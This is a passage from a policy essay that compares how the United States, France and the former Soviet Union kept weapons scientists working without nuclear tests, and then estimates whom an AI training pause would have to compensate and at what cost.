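This unbroken series of favourable assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, so other results are worth checking. If Siegfried Hecker was right that a director would need great courage to ask for a test, the assessments might have stayed favourable even if some directors had private doubts.

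Roger Batzel argued in 1977 that something always changes when a factory tries to copy an old weapon. The team that rebuilt the W76, a Navy missile warhead and the most numerous in the stockpile, tried to limit such changes. Hannah, who chaired the project group, told Medalia that the team kept the nuclear parts as close to the original as it could. When it did not fully understand how workers had made a material, it repeated the old process as exactly as possible, and it went to considerable trouble to restart production of a material called Fogbank. It also fitted a better system for supplying boost gas to give the warhead more margin for error, a kind of remedy the JASON panel had recommended in 1995. Nobody has exploded a rebuilt W76, so confidence in it depends on how closely it matches the tested design.

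Studies of how long plutonium cores last were more conclusive. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore concluded that the cores of most types would last at least 100 years, and JASON reviewed their work and agreed. Research continues, and Defense Daily's *NNSA, Nuclear Weapons Fully Funded Through Compromise Bill* reported that Congress later ordered JASON to assess the laboratories' plan for it.

This finding made a new core factory less urgent, but the government is building two, partly because some of the new warheads need new cores. Congress wants the two factories to be able to make 80 cores a year. Senator Jack Reed said in May 2026 that Los Alamos appeared to be on track to make 30 a year and that the second factory, in South Carolina, might cost $20 billion. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, called that price unacceptable.

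The National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, opened in 2009 and missed its first deadline for ignition in 2012. In December 2022 a fuel pellet released 3.15 megajoules, more than the 2.05 the laser had delivered to the target. Wright told the senators that the record was now 8.6 megajoules and that no other country had achieved ignition. Ignition is a scientific success, but the directors had already vouched for the weapons for a quarter of a century without it. Ray Kidder's view in the 1990s that the laser would help the stockpile only indirectly has proved fairly accurate.

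The laser now has more direct military uses. Williams said it helps check whether electronics can survive a nearby nuclear explosion, a job test crews once did in tunnels in Nevada. Collins (2025) reports in *LLNL Tests Weapons-Grade Plutonium* that Livermore has also tested weapons-grade plutonium to see whether warheads could get through enemy defences.

Keeping good scientists remains difficult. Williams praised laboratory staff who stayed in government work instead of going to industry "and certainly making more money". In early 2025 Wright dismissed a group of NNSA employees because he misunderstood their job status. He told the senators that he reversed the decision within 24 hours and that all but two came back. The dismissed employees were government staff, not laboratory scientists, but the safeguards had promised to attract and retain the people the programme depended on.

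### Two to three years' notice

The United States is supposed to be able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. President Clinton set this goal in 1993, and it still applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). President Biden's 2022 policy calls only for a simple test within 36 months, using a warhead from the stockpile and a limited set of instruments. It also assumes that the government will get around any laws and regulations that would prevent the test.

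In 2002 the Energy Department's inspector general warned that even the goal of being ready to test within three years was at risk as experienced test staff retired. The Bush administration then tried to shorten this to 18 months, but Congress would fund only a 24-month goal. Since 2010 the NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness, so Congress and its auditors cannot judge readiness even by its cost. The agency relies on other work, especially subcritical experiments, to keep its crews in practice. It had carried out 34 of these experiments by May 2024.

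A 2012 National Academies study found that safety and environmental rules accounted for more of the delay before a test than equipment or technical needs. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, so a crude test might come sooner than the official estimate. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, wants to cut the lead time to six months.

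The work that supports readiness also has funding problems. In April 2026 Representative Susie Lee of Nevada complained to Wright about unstable funding for the underground complex used for subcritical experiments, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee told the NNSA to brief Congress on its readiness for explosive tests.

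### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, on his way to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced online that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), a briefing by an arms control research group, notes that Vladimir Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Those tests were of delivery systems, not warheads, so it was unclear what Trump wanted to match.

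Trump's officials at first played down the order. Vice President JD Vance said that the arsenal worked but that "you got to keep on top of it over time", according to The New York Times' *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing after decades revives a Cold War debate*. Wright said the tests would be "noncritical explosions" of weapon systems, with no nuclear blast, according to Defense Daily's *Restarting explosive nuclear testing is a bad idea*. The laboratories were already doing such work. But Trump told CBS News that Russia and China were testing secretly and that "we're gonna test, because they test and others test", RFE/RL reported.

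In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, supported the stronger reading, telling a conference in Geneva that Trump had meant Russian and Chinese tests with a nuclear yield. He spoke the day after New START expired. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, cites this speech in arguing for the order. The United States also accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Later in February 2026, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests of its own, according to AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026).

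The evidence against China is uncertain. Daryl Kimball said in an October speech, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations were inconclusive. Short-notice inspections could help settle such questions, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and the United States is one of the countries delaying that.

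Since then the administration has done more to detect other countries' tests than to prepare its own, at least in public. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a large chemical explosion in an underground cavern in Nevada (NNSA, 2026). It used a cavern because a cavity muffles the shock sent through the ground, and a country could hide a small nuclear test this way. The following week, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing Beijing to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992.

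Trump has not withdrawn the order, and pressure to carry it out continues. In November 2026 the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey called for new tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack, according to *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (Bolt, 2026). General Lemnitzer wanted to know much the same thing in 1961. If Luckey means the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, the 1963 treaty still forbids the kind of test that could reproduce it.

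### Where the laboratories stand

The serving directors are not campaigning for tests, as Edward Teller and Harold Agnew did, but they have not publicly opposed Trump's order. They address only the technical question, saying that the stockpile does not need tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putting Science to Work for Security* goes further and says the directors consider a return to testing neither desirable nor required. The Union is an advocacy group describing other people's views, so the word "desirable" should be read with caution.

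Wright made the same distinction between technical and political reasons at the May hearing. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada pressed him until he said that "there is not a need for explosive testing" to assure reliability, but he added that a president might have other reasons to test. Williams, who had told Rosen at his confirmation hearing that he would not advise testing, now called testing a "multidimensional" question for the president.

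Former directors speak more freely. Jill Hruby, who once ran Sandia and later the NNSA, said that very small tests would add information but that stewardship did not need them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Her view is close to JASON's judgement in 1995 and suggests that matching the alleged Chinese test would serve a political purpose more than a technical one. Hecker, who had still wanted very small tests in 1995, argued against resuming testing in November 2025. He reasoned that the United States has carried out far more tests than Russia or China and has much better computer models, so a general return to testing would help its rivals catch up.

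Thirty years of funding probably contributed to this change. The laboratories now have lasers, computers and staff who have built their careers working without tests. They also have more weapons work than at any time since the Cold War, and a test would add little to it. But funding cannot be the whole explanation, because Hecker's argument about rivals would hold however much funding the laboratories received.

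The laboratories' position could still change. In 1995 JASON assumed that the country would design no new weapons, and every favourable assessment since has concerned warheads descended from tested designs. Wright told the senators that the country had lost its "mojo a bit, in designing new weapons" and needed to build new capabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear new designs will lead to demands for tests. The laboratories themselves could make those demands, since their directors would have to vouch for weapons unlike any the country has tested.

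## How France and Russia kept their weapons scientists without tests

France and Russia also stopped testing in the 1990s, but neither government needed a two-thirds vote in a senate. A French president could start or stop tests on his own authority. In Russia, the Soviet state that had employed the weapons scientists had just collapsed. Comparing the two countries with the United States therefore helps to show which measures American politics required and which any country needs to keep weapons scientists at work without tests.

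### Mitterrand stops without asking

French warheads come from the weapons directorate of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state atomic energy agency. In 1989 its staff began to consider how they would work if a treaty restricted tests. In 1991 their director, Roger Baléras, launched a programme called PALEN to prepare for fewer tests, but not for a complete halt. President François Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992. According to the directorate's official history, CEA (2025), he did so "without real consultation", and the people who worked on the deterrent could not understand why.

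Baléras wanted more tests before he would rely on simulation. Some of these tests would try out "robust" warheads, whose performance would hardly change if materials aged or a factory altered a process. Others would use many instruments to check the physics in the computer programs. The directorate had also studied how hard the Americans found it to resume testing and approve new warheads after their 1958–1961 pause.

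In July 1993, to calm the dispute, Mitterrand appointed a commission under Admiral Jacques Lanxade, the head of the armed forces. It concluded that France should resume testing, but Mitterrand still refused. In a May 1994 speech, which CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) reprints, he asked for a complete simulation that could produce the weapons of 2010 without new tests. He told the scientists that if this was difficult, it was their job to find a way.

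### Six last tests

Jacques Chirac, who succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995, gave the directorate its tests. On 13 June he announced a final series, after which France would sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Faure (1995), in *Nucléaire, espace et services communs*, a report to the French Senate, set out three purposes:

- to complete the approval of the TN 75, a new warhead for submarine missiles, which the moratorium had interrupted;
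- to prove the robust designs, which gave up some performance for wider margins;
- to measure how small changes in a device affected the explosion, as reference data for the simulation programs.

Chirac had allowed for up to eight explosions. The directorate carried out six in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, one for the TN 75 and five for the move to simulation. The tests drew fierce protests from Australia, New Zealand and Japan, and calls for a boycott of French goods.

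In 1993 Hazel O'Leary refused the American laboratories some similar tests, which Sidney Drell believed their directors wanted in return for supporting a treaty. Chirac in effect made that exchange with the French laboratories by allowing them to test.

Faure argued that France needed the tests more than its rivals. It had carried out about 200, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and Russia over 700, so France had less data to check a simulation against. Borrowing American methods would have been awkward, because the two countries used different technologies and France wanted an independent deterrent. France also planned to replace its warheads after about 20 years, so its designers would soon need a new warhead they could trust. The defence ministry later told the National Assembly that the next generation of warheads had drawn directly on the final tests.

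Faure went too far, however, in claiming that a longer moratorium would have made the deterrent gradually obsolete. The TN 75 entered service in 1997, and the directorate has since extended its life three times, most recently in 2021. The United States also considered more robust replacement warheads but had dropped the idea by 2008. By then, according to von Hippel, most of its weapons establishment had decided that the existing designs were good enough. France could probably have kept a working deterrent for decades with only the TN 75 test. The other five tests made it easier to introduce new warheads.

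On 10 August 1995 France backed a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. Clinton announced the same position a day later (Cornwell 1995, *US backs end to nuclear testing*). His officials had already told Siegfried Hecker of the decision in the first week of August, although Faure presents the Americans as following the French lead. France signed the treaty in September 1996 and ratified it on 6 April 1998, the same day as Britain. The two were the first nuclear-armed states to ratify it.

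The weapons scientists' attitude had changed by then. In August 1995 Baléras's successor publicly defended the final test series and told critics who really opposed the deterrent to say so instead of hiding behind supposed quarrels between experts. Chirac's tests gave the scientists more confidence in a ban, but their directorate had never been able to block one. Mitterrand had kept testing suspended for three years against its advice and that of his own commission.

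### A laser eleven years late

Like the American programme, the simulation programme France promised with its final tests combined better physical models, faster computers and laboratory experiments. AIRIX, an X-ray machine much like the one at Los Alamos, began operating at the end of 1999. The directorate later moved it to Valduc in Burgundy, where France and Britain have shared a larger installation since 2014. The programme's computers in the early 2020s were about 20,000 times faster than the first one it bought, in 2001.

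The most expensive part was the Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux, the French counterpart of Livermore's National Ignition Facility. France and the United States agreed in 1994 to share some of the development work. Faure describes the original plan. The later figures come from CEA, a minister's answer in the Assemblée nationale's *Question orale n° 718* (2014), and *Le laser Megajoule* (2024), an article on the laser's website.

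| Laser Mégajoule | Plan in 1995 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First experiments | 2003 | 2014 |
| Cost | 6 billion francs (about €0.9 billion) | More than €3 billion |
| Beams | 240 | 88 by mid-2024, of 176 now planned |
| Energy | 1.8 megajoules | 0.33 megajoules by mid-2024, with a goal of 1.3 |

The laser's delay seems to have done little harm to the deterrent. In 2009 a deputy worried that the laser's troubles put French credibility at risk. The defence ministry replied, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 44343*, that it could safely postpone the laser and that doing so would help control the technical risks. That year the directorate approved a new warhead for aircraft, which it calls the first in the world to rely on simulation, and a new submarine warhead followed in 2016. The ministry said that calculation and the final tests were enough for both, and that the laser would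 be used for their successors. The ministry had reason to play down the delay, but the warheads did enter service. As in the United States, the biggest machine contributed least to the first weapons the programme had to guarantee.

Campaigners objected to such machines for a different reason. *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues, April 1995) argued that a ban was supposed to stop countries from developing weapons, and that laboratories able to replace tests would defeat this purpose. The two new French warheads partly support this argument. But the defence ministry told the Assemblée nationale that simulation could only maintain weapons perfected in the final test series and would not allow scientists to design new types.

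French and American spending moved in opposite directions. France's nuclear deterrent budget fell from €5.94 billion in 1990 to €2.96 billion in 2003, after inflation, according to the Assemblée nationale. The French defence ministry has estimated that guaranteeing the weapons by simulation costs 60 per cent less than it did with tests. Victor Reis and his colleagues had warned that American stewardship would not save money.

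Much of the French saving came from closures. By 1998 France had dismantled its Pacific test centre, which had needed ships, aircraft and a garrison. It also gave up its land-based missiles, shut the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and in 1999 closed Limeil, one of the directorate's research centres. The United States, by contrast, kept its Nevada test site open, and Clinton promised to keep all three American weapons laboratories.

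According to the Sénat, France also agreed to guarantee French Polynesia ten years of payments to make up for the income lost when the test centre closed. None of the six American safeguards compensated a community.

Dismantling the test centre also removed France's easiest way to resume testing. American laboratory directors can still tell the president each year that they need a test, and the US promise to stay ready to conduct one makes that warning more credible. French directors would first have to ask for a new test site. The directorate therefore had little leverage when the government cut nuclear spending more sharply than other defence spending in 1998 and 1999.

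### Gorbachev stops alone

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Von Hippel writes that the pause impressed the Western public, but the Reagan administration did not join it. Gorbachev extended it through 1986, until pressure from the Soviet military forced him to resume testing in February 1987.

The United States kept testing while the Soviet Union did not, so Soviet officers could complain that only their rivals were learning from tests. New laboratories and higher salaries would not have resolved that complaint. The American bargain of the 1990s was easier to reach partly because Moscow had already stopped testing.

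Public anger ended Soviet testing. In February 1989 an underground explosion leaked radiation at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its tests, and the protests that followed closed the site. The testers moved to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Facing international protests, they carried out only one more explosion there, on 24 October 1990, the last test that Moscow has acknowledged.

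### Twenty dollars a day

When the Soviet Union broke up, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked at its institutes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Many lost government work or took large pay cuts. In 1991 the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics institute, got a third of its income from industrial contracts, and salaries made up a quarter of its spending, according to figures the National Academies collected. By 1995 the contracts had gone and salaries made up 65 per cent of spending, while the share for research and equipment had fallen from at least 40 per cent to 7 per cent or less. When extra money arrived, it usually went on wages that were months overdue.

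Western governments feared that impoverished weapons scientists would sell what they knew to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay such scientists for peaceful research. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed a year later.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) explains how scientists got the money. A team sent a proposal through its institute to its own government, which had to approve the project and certify the applicants' weapons experience. The centre then passed the proposal to the donors. Officials in Washington checked that the work did not conflict with American policy and could not help anyone build weapons. They turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites because it could also have launched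 several warheads. Advisers from the American national laboratories and other scientists judged the research itself. The reviewers normally rejected teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons experts.

The centres paid the scientists directly, into personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Their institutes could claim at most a tenth of a project's cost for overheads.

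By the end of 2000 American money had supported 590 projects, employing about 9,700 senior scientists, or between an eighth and a third of the total. But most worked on the projects only part-time. In 2000 three quarters spent four and a half months or less on them, which would have earned each about $2,000 at most. Congress had provided $227 million for the two centres since 1994, roughly what the American weapons programme spent in three weeks.

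The US Energy Department ran two related programs. The larger, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, also paid scientists and tried to turn their research into commercial products. The smaller tried to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

### What the auditors found

In 1996 the National Academies judged the Moscow centre cheap and successful. Later audits were more critical, especially of the US Energy Department's schemes. In 1999 GAO found that some scientists in these schemes were still assisting weapons programmes in Russia and other countries, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of GAO's report. One scheme had spent 63 per cent of its money in the United States and benefited American laboratories more than Russian scientists.

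Continued work on Russian weapons is hardly surprising, since a grant covered only a few months and the scientist remained employed at the same institute for the rest of the year. The agreements did not let auditors ask what he did there. Help for other countries is more serious, because the grants were meant to prevent it. But the fact that some scientists gave such help does not show that the grants failed, since more might have sold their knowledge without them. The State Department could not measure whether the grants reduced such sales, because it knew little about what the scientists did outside the programme. It also had no access to four military biological institutes that never applied for grants.

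By 2008 the Energy Department's main scheme had drifted from its purpose. GAO examined 97 projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported that about 15 per cent of the scientists GAO checked were born in 1970 or later, making them too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise emigrate to the West. This is the most direct evidence that the payments reduced emigration, though it comes from institutes that benefited from them. It also suggests that American money was helping former weapons institutes renew their staff.

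The programme had no planned end. The department had carried over large unspent sums every year since 1998, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* testimony urged it to reassess the programme and draw up an exit strategy. The department saw no need for a reassessment. Russia left first. By 2010 it could again afford to pay its own weapons scientists, and that year it announced that it would withdraw from the Moscow centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

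### Paying scientists to stay and paying them to stay away

The foreign payments were not meant to win the scientists' consent to a test ban. Soviet testing had ended more than three years before the first grants, and the donors asked the scientists only for peaceful research. Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

| | France | Former Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
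| Who paid | The French state | Mainly the United States, the European Union and Japan |
| Who received the money | The weapons directorate | Individual scientists, with a little for their institutes |
| Work bought | Warhead design and upkeep without tests | Part-time civilian research |
| Main aim | A deterrent that would last under a ban | To stop expertise reaching other countries |
| When payment fell or ended | The laser came late, but new warheads entered service | Scientists went back to their institutes, and donors could not follow them |

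Keeping experienced designers and attracting young ones was a stated goal at Los Alamos and Livermore, but when Russian institutes reported that American grants helped them do the same, GAO counted it as a failure. The French and American programmes could keep their people fairly easily because they paid them to continue in their chosen profession. The Moscow centre had the harder job of drawing scientists into other work, and it offered most of them a few months' pay at a time.

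## Whom an AI pause would have to compensate, and at what cost

When governments stopped nuclear tests, they were dealing with people on their own payroll. An AI pause, meaning a halt by agreement or law to training AI systems beyond a set level of capability or computing power, would mostly affect private companies. The government that told the American weapons laboratories to stop testing was also their only customer, so it could give them other work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk presenting a draft treaty, Scher (2025) named private ownership as a key difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. He also said that more powerful AI is both more useful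 and more dangerous. A pause would therefore deprive customers of more useful AI, whereas only the armed services wanted better warheads.

### Five groups with something to lose

| | How they could block or weaken a pause | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Lobby, sue, or train models in secret | Income from future models, and perhaps their market position |
| Investors | Press companies to resist | Growth that share prices already assume |
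| Researchers | Join a project outside the pause | Their chosen work, and some of the value of their shares |
| Chip makers and data-centre owners | Supply hardware for forbidden training | Orders for new chips and buildings |
| Governments | Refuse to pass or enforce it | Economic and military advantage over rivals |

Companies could go on selling their existing models, so each one's loss would depend on where it stood when the pause began. The leader would keep its lead without paying to train the next model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company in second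 place would lose its chance to catch up, so it would have a better claim to compensation than the leader, provided that someone could estimate what that chance was worth.

Investors stand to lose the most money. Scher compared the AI industry with the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out. He put that market at about $10 billion when governments agreed the treaty, and the stock market value of the chip designer Nvidia at $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures measure different things, and Scher roughly estimated that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

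Chip makers and data-centre owners would lose less from a ban on training than one might expect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require owners to keep any large group of AI chips in a monitored facility, where they could still run existing models. The owners would have to accept inspections but would keep most of their present customers. Nvidia and the construction firms would lose more, because they depend on future orders.

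A pause would have few AI researchers to compensate. Scher counted 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, or perhaps 100,000 people including hardware companies and others. The lower count is probably out of date, since 1,386 employees of these companies signed one statement in 2026. AI researchers have less to fear from a pause than weapons designers had from a test ban, because weapons designers had few legal buyers for their skills, while AI researchers could find well-paid work at almost any software company. But a government that wanted to keep them on safety research would have to outbid those employers.

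Governments are the hardest group to compensate, because no higher authority exists to do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. The politics of 2026 are also the reverse of 1995, when a president who wanted a test ban had to win over reluctant laboratories. President Trump has resisted calls by the heads of several AI companies for more oversight, according to the Associated Press report by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. After technology leaders met Trump at the White House in late September, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

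### What the companies say they would need

Some companies once promised to pause whether or not others did. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology advanced faster than its safety measures. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025 and accuses all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the company for this, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

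Company leaders now make any halt depend on what their competitors do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. In February, the month Anthropic dropped its promise, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

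Their employees gave the same reason in July when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI research that AI itself increasingly carries out. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing this research deliberately, but it does not ask for a halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

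Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. He also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get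 rules that favour the leading companies.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he still wanted to slow down. By early December he was proposing that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The November and December positions are consistent if Amodei doubts that China would agree to such a freeze. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he named no test for deciding whether it is.

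None of these leaders asked for money. In 1995 the laboratory directors wanted a funded programme and a way back to testing, both of which their own government could promise. The AI companies want assurance that their competitors will stop too, which no payment to Anthropic or OpenAI can provide. The companies' silence about money is only weak evidence that they don't want it, because a company that demanded payment to stop doing something dangerous would look terrible. Nobody in government has offered to pay them either, so they have had no reason to name a price.

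### What the pause proposals offer

Writers who want a pause have given little thought to compensation. Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, which they acknowledge "would impose costs on industry and financial markets". They suggest interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes to check that researchers comply, but in their main text they propose no salaries, grants or new jobs for the people whose work they would prohibit. Scher suggested in his talk that governments could borrow the methods that stop American intelligence staff from defecting.

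Their inducements are for countries, which could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. Scher compared this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power as "sort of compensation" for giving up the bomb.

The most developed plan for redirecting companies is *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Its simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder option would require them to use, for example, at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving their models. Companies would have to either publish most of the safety research, so that none could use the quota to gain a secret advantage,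 or donate the computing power to safety non-profits.

Under this plan the companies would keep earning money, and many researchers would move to safety work in the same building. But the companies would pay for that work themselves, whereas American taxpayers paid for stockpile stewardship. The plan is more like the 1963 treaty, which let the laboratories keep testing underground. Letting AI companies keep selling existing models could similarly make a pause easier for them to accept, at no cost to the taxpayer.

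Two related sets of recommendations come closer to proposing public support. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes incentives for companies to move resources elsewhere once automated AI research passes a danger threshold. These could be grants or tax breaks, which would be a form of compensation, or penalties for companies that refuse to move. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours speeding up defensive and commercial uses of AI.

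Campaigners have mostly proposed reciprocity rather than compensation. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, wrote that nobody can expect companies or countries to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for long while others continue. It proposed a global pause so that no one would have to take that risk.

### Paying people and paying investors

The cost of compensation depends almost entirely on who receives it. A rough calculation needs three assumptions:

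- The core group is 10,000 researchers, within the "thousands or tens of thousands" who Scher and colleagues think could contribute to the restricted research. Each costs $1 million a year in salary and shares.
- A wider group is Scher's 100,000 people, at an average of $400,000.
- The leading companies' capital spending is at least $600 billion a year. At the start of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion between them, and Microsoft would add at least another $100 billion.

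The regular 2026 budget for American nuclear weapons activities, $20.4 billion, serves as the yardstick.

| | $ billion a year | Multiple of the weapons budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the core researchers | 10 | 0.5 |
| Pay for the wider group | 40 | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons activities | 20 | 1 |
| Capital spending by four companies | At least 600 | About 30 |

The pay figures are guesses, but even large errors would not change the comparison. If each core researcher cost $3 million, the total would be $30 billion, only a twentieth of the capital spending. The United States could clearly afford to pay the core group, but the programme would still be large, since the part of the weapons budget that best measures the cost of going without tests is only $3.3 billion.

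During a pause, data centres would still earn money from existing models, and companies could cancel some of next year's orders, so investors' losses would not equal capital spending. But the figure shows how much they are staking on future growth. Guaranteeing them a 10 per cent return on one year's spending would cost the government $60 billion a year, about three times the weapons budget. A 10 per cent fall in Nvidia's shares from their August 2025 value would cost shareholders $400 billion, or nearly 20 years of that budget. No government is likely to insure investors on this scale, and shareholders bought knowing that regulators might intervene.

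Paying researchers is hard to separate from compensating investors, for two reasons. Researchers own shares in their companies, so a promise to protect their wealth as well as their pay would require the government to compensate shareholders. Safety researchers also need computing power. The weapons laboratories got lasers and supercomputers as well as salaries, and the AI Futures Project notes that some safety research uses a great deal of computing. If the government paid for that plan's 25 per cent share, the bill could reach $150 billion a year, if capital spending is any guide to the cost. Requiring companies to provide the computing power as a condition of staying in business would be far cheaper.

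### Whether paying the researchers would help

One reason to pay is to reduce resistance. Stewardship funding helped the laboratory directors tell the Joint Chiefs' chairman in 1995 that they did not absolutely have to test. AI researchers have no comparable veto, and the Senate would not ask them to certify anything. Some already support a ban without being offered money. Cappelletti names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among those endorsing a bill to ban superintelligence. But their employers and the companies' investors would still object, so paying researchers would do little to get a pause through Congress.

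Once a pause began, paying AI researchers to work on safety would also keep them where inspectors could find them. Researchers with nothing interesting to do might join a secret project or a company abroad, as Western governments feared Soviet weapons scientists would. Safety work would also make good use of the pause. Amodei argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He has a commercial interest in saying that his models are worth studying rather than stopping, but if he is right, studying them would give researchers in a paid safety programme full-time work, which the Moscow centre's grants often failed to give weapons scientists.

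This case is weakening as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic reported in June that its models were writing most of its code, according to Nolan. Scher warned that counting researchers is useful only while people, not AI systems, do the work a treaty restricts. If a few engineers with enough chips could replace a large team, paying the rest of the team to stay away would achieve little. A payment scheme would therefore work best early, and alongside controls on chips.

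Many people would find it offensive to pay the AI researchers who created the danger. They could fairly add that these researchers are already rich and can easily find other jobs, and that the weapons laboratories, unlike AI companies, built their warheads on government orders. A government could partly answer this complaint by paying only for new work at ordinary research salaries, with nothing for past work or lost share value, but the best researchers might refuse those terms. At $300,000 each, 10,000 researchers would cost $3 billion a year, about the same as the research part of the weapons budget.

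Compensation could also encourage companies to rush towards a dangerous threshold if they expected payment for stopping near it, and newcomers might start projects just to be bought out. The safest remedy is to limit eligibility to people who held relevant jobs before the scheme was announced. Even that limit would need enforcing, as the American grants meant for Soviet weapons scientists showed.

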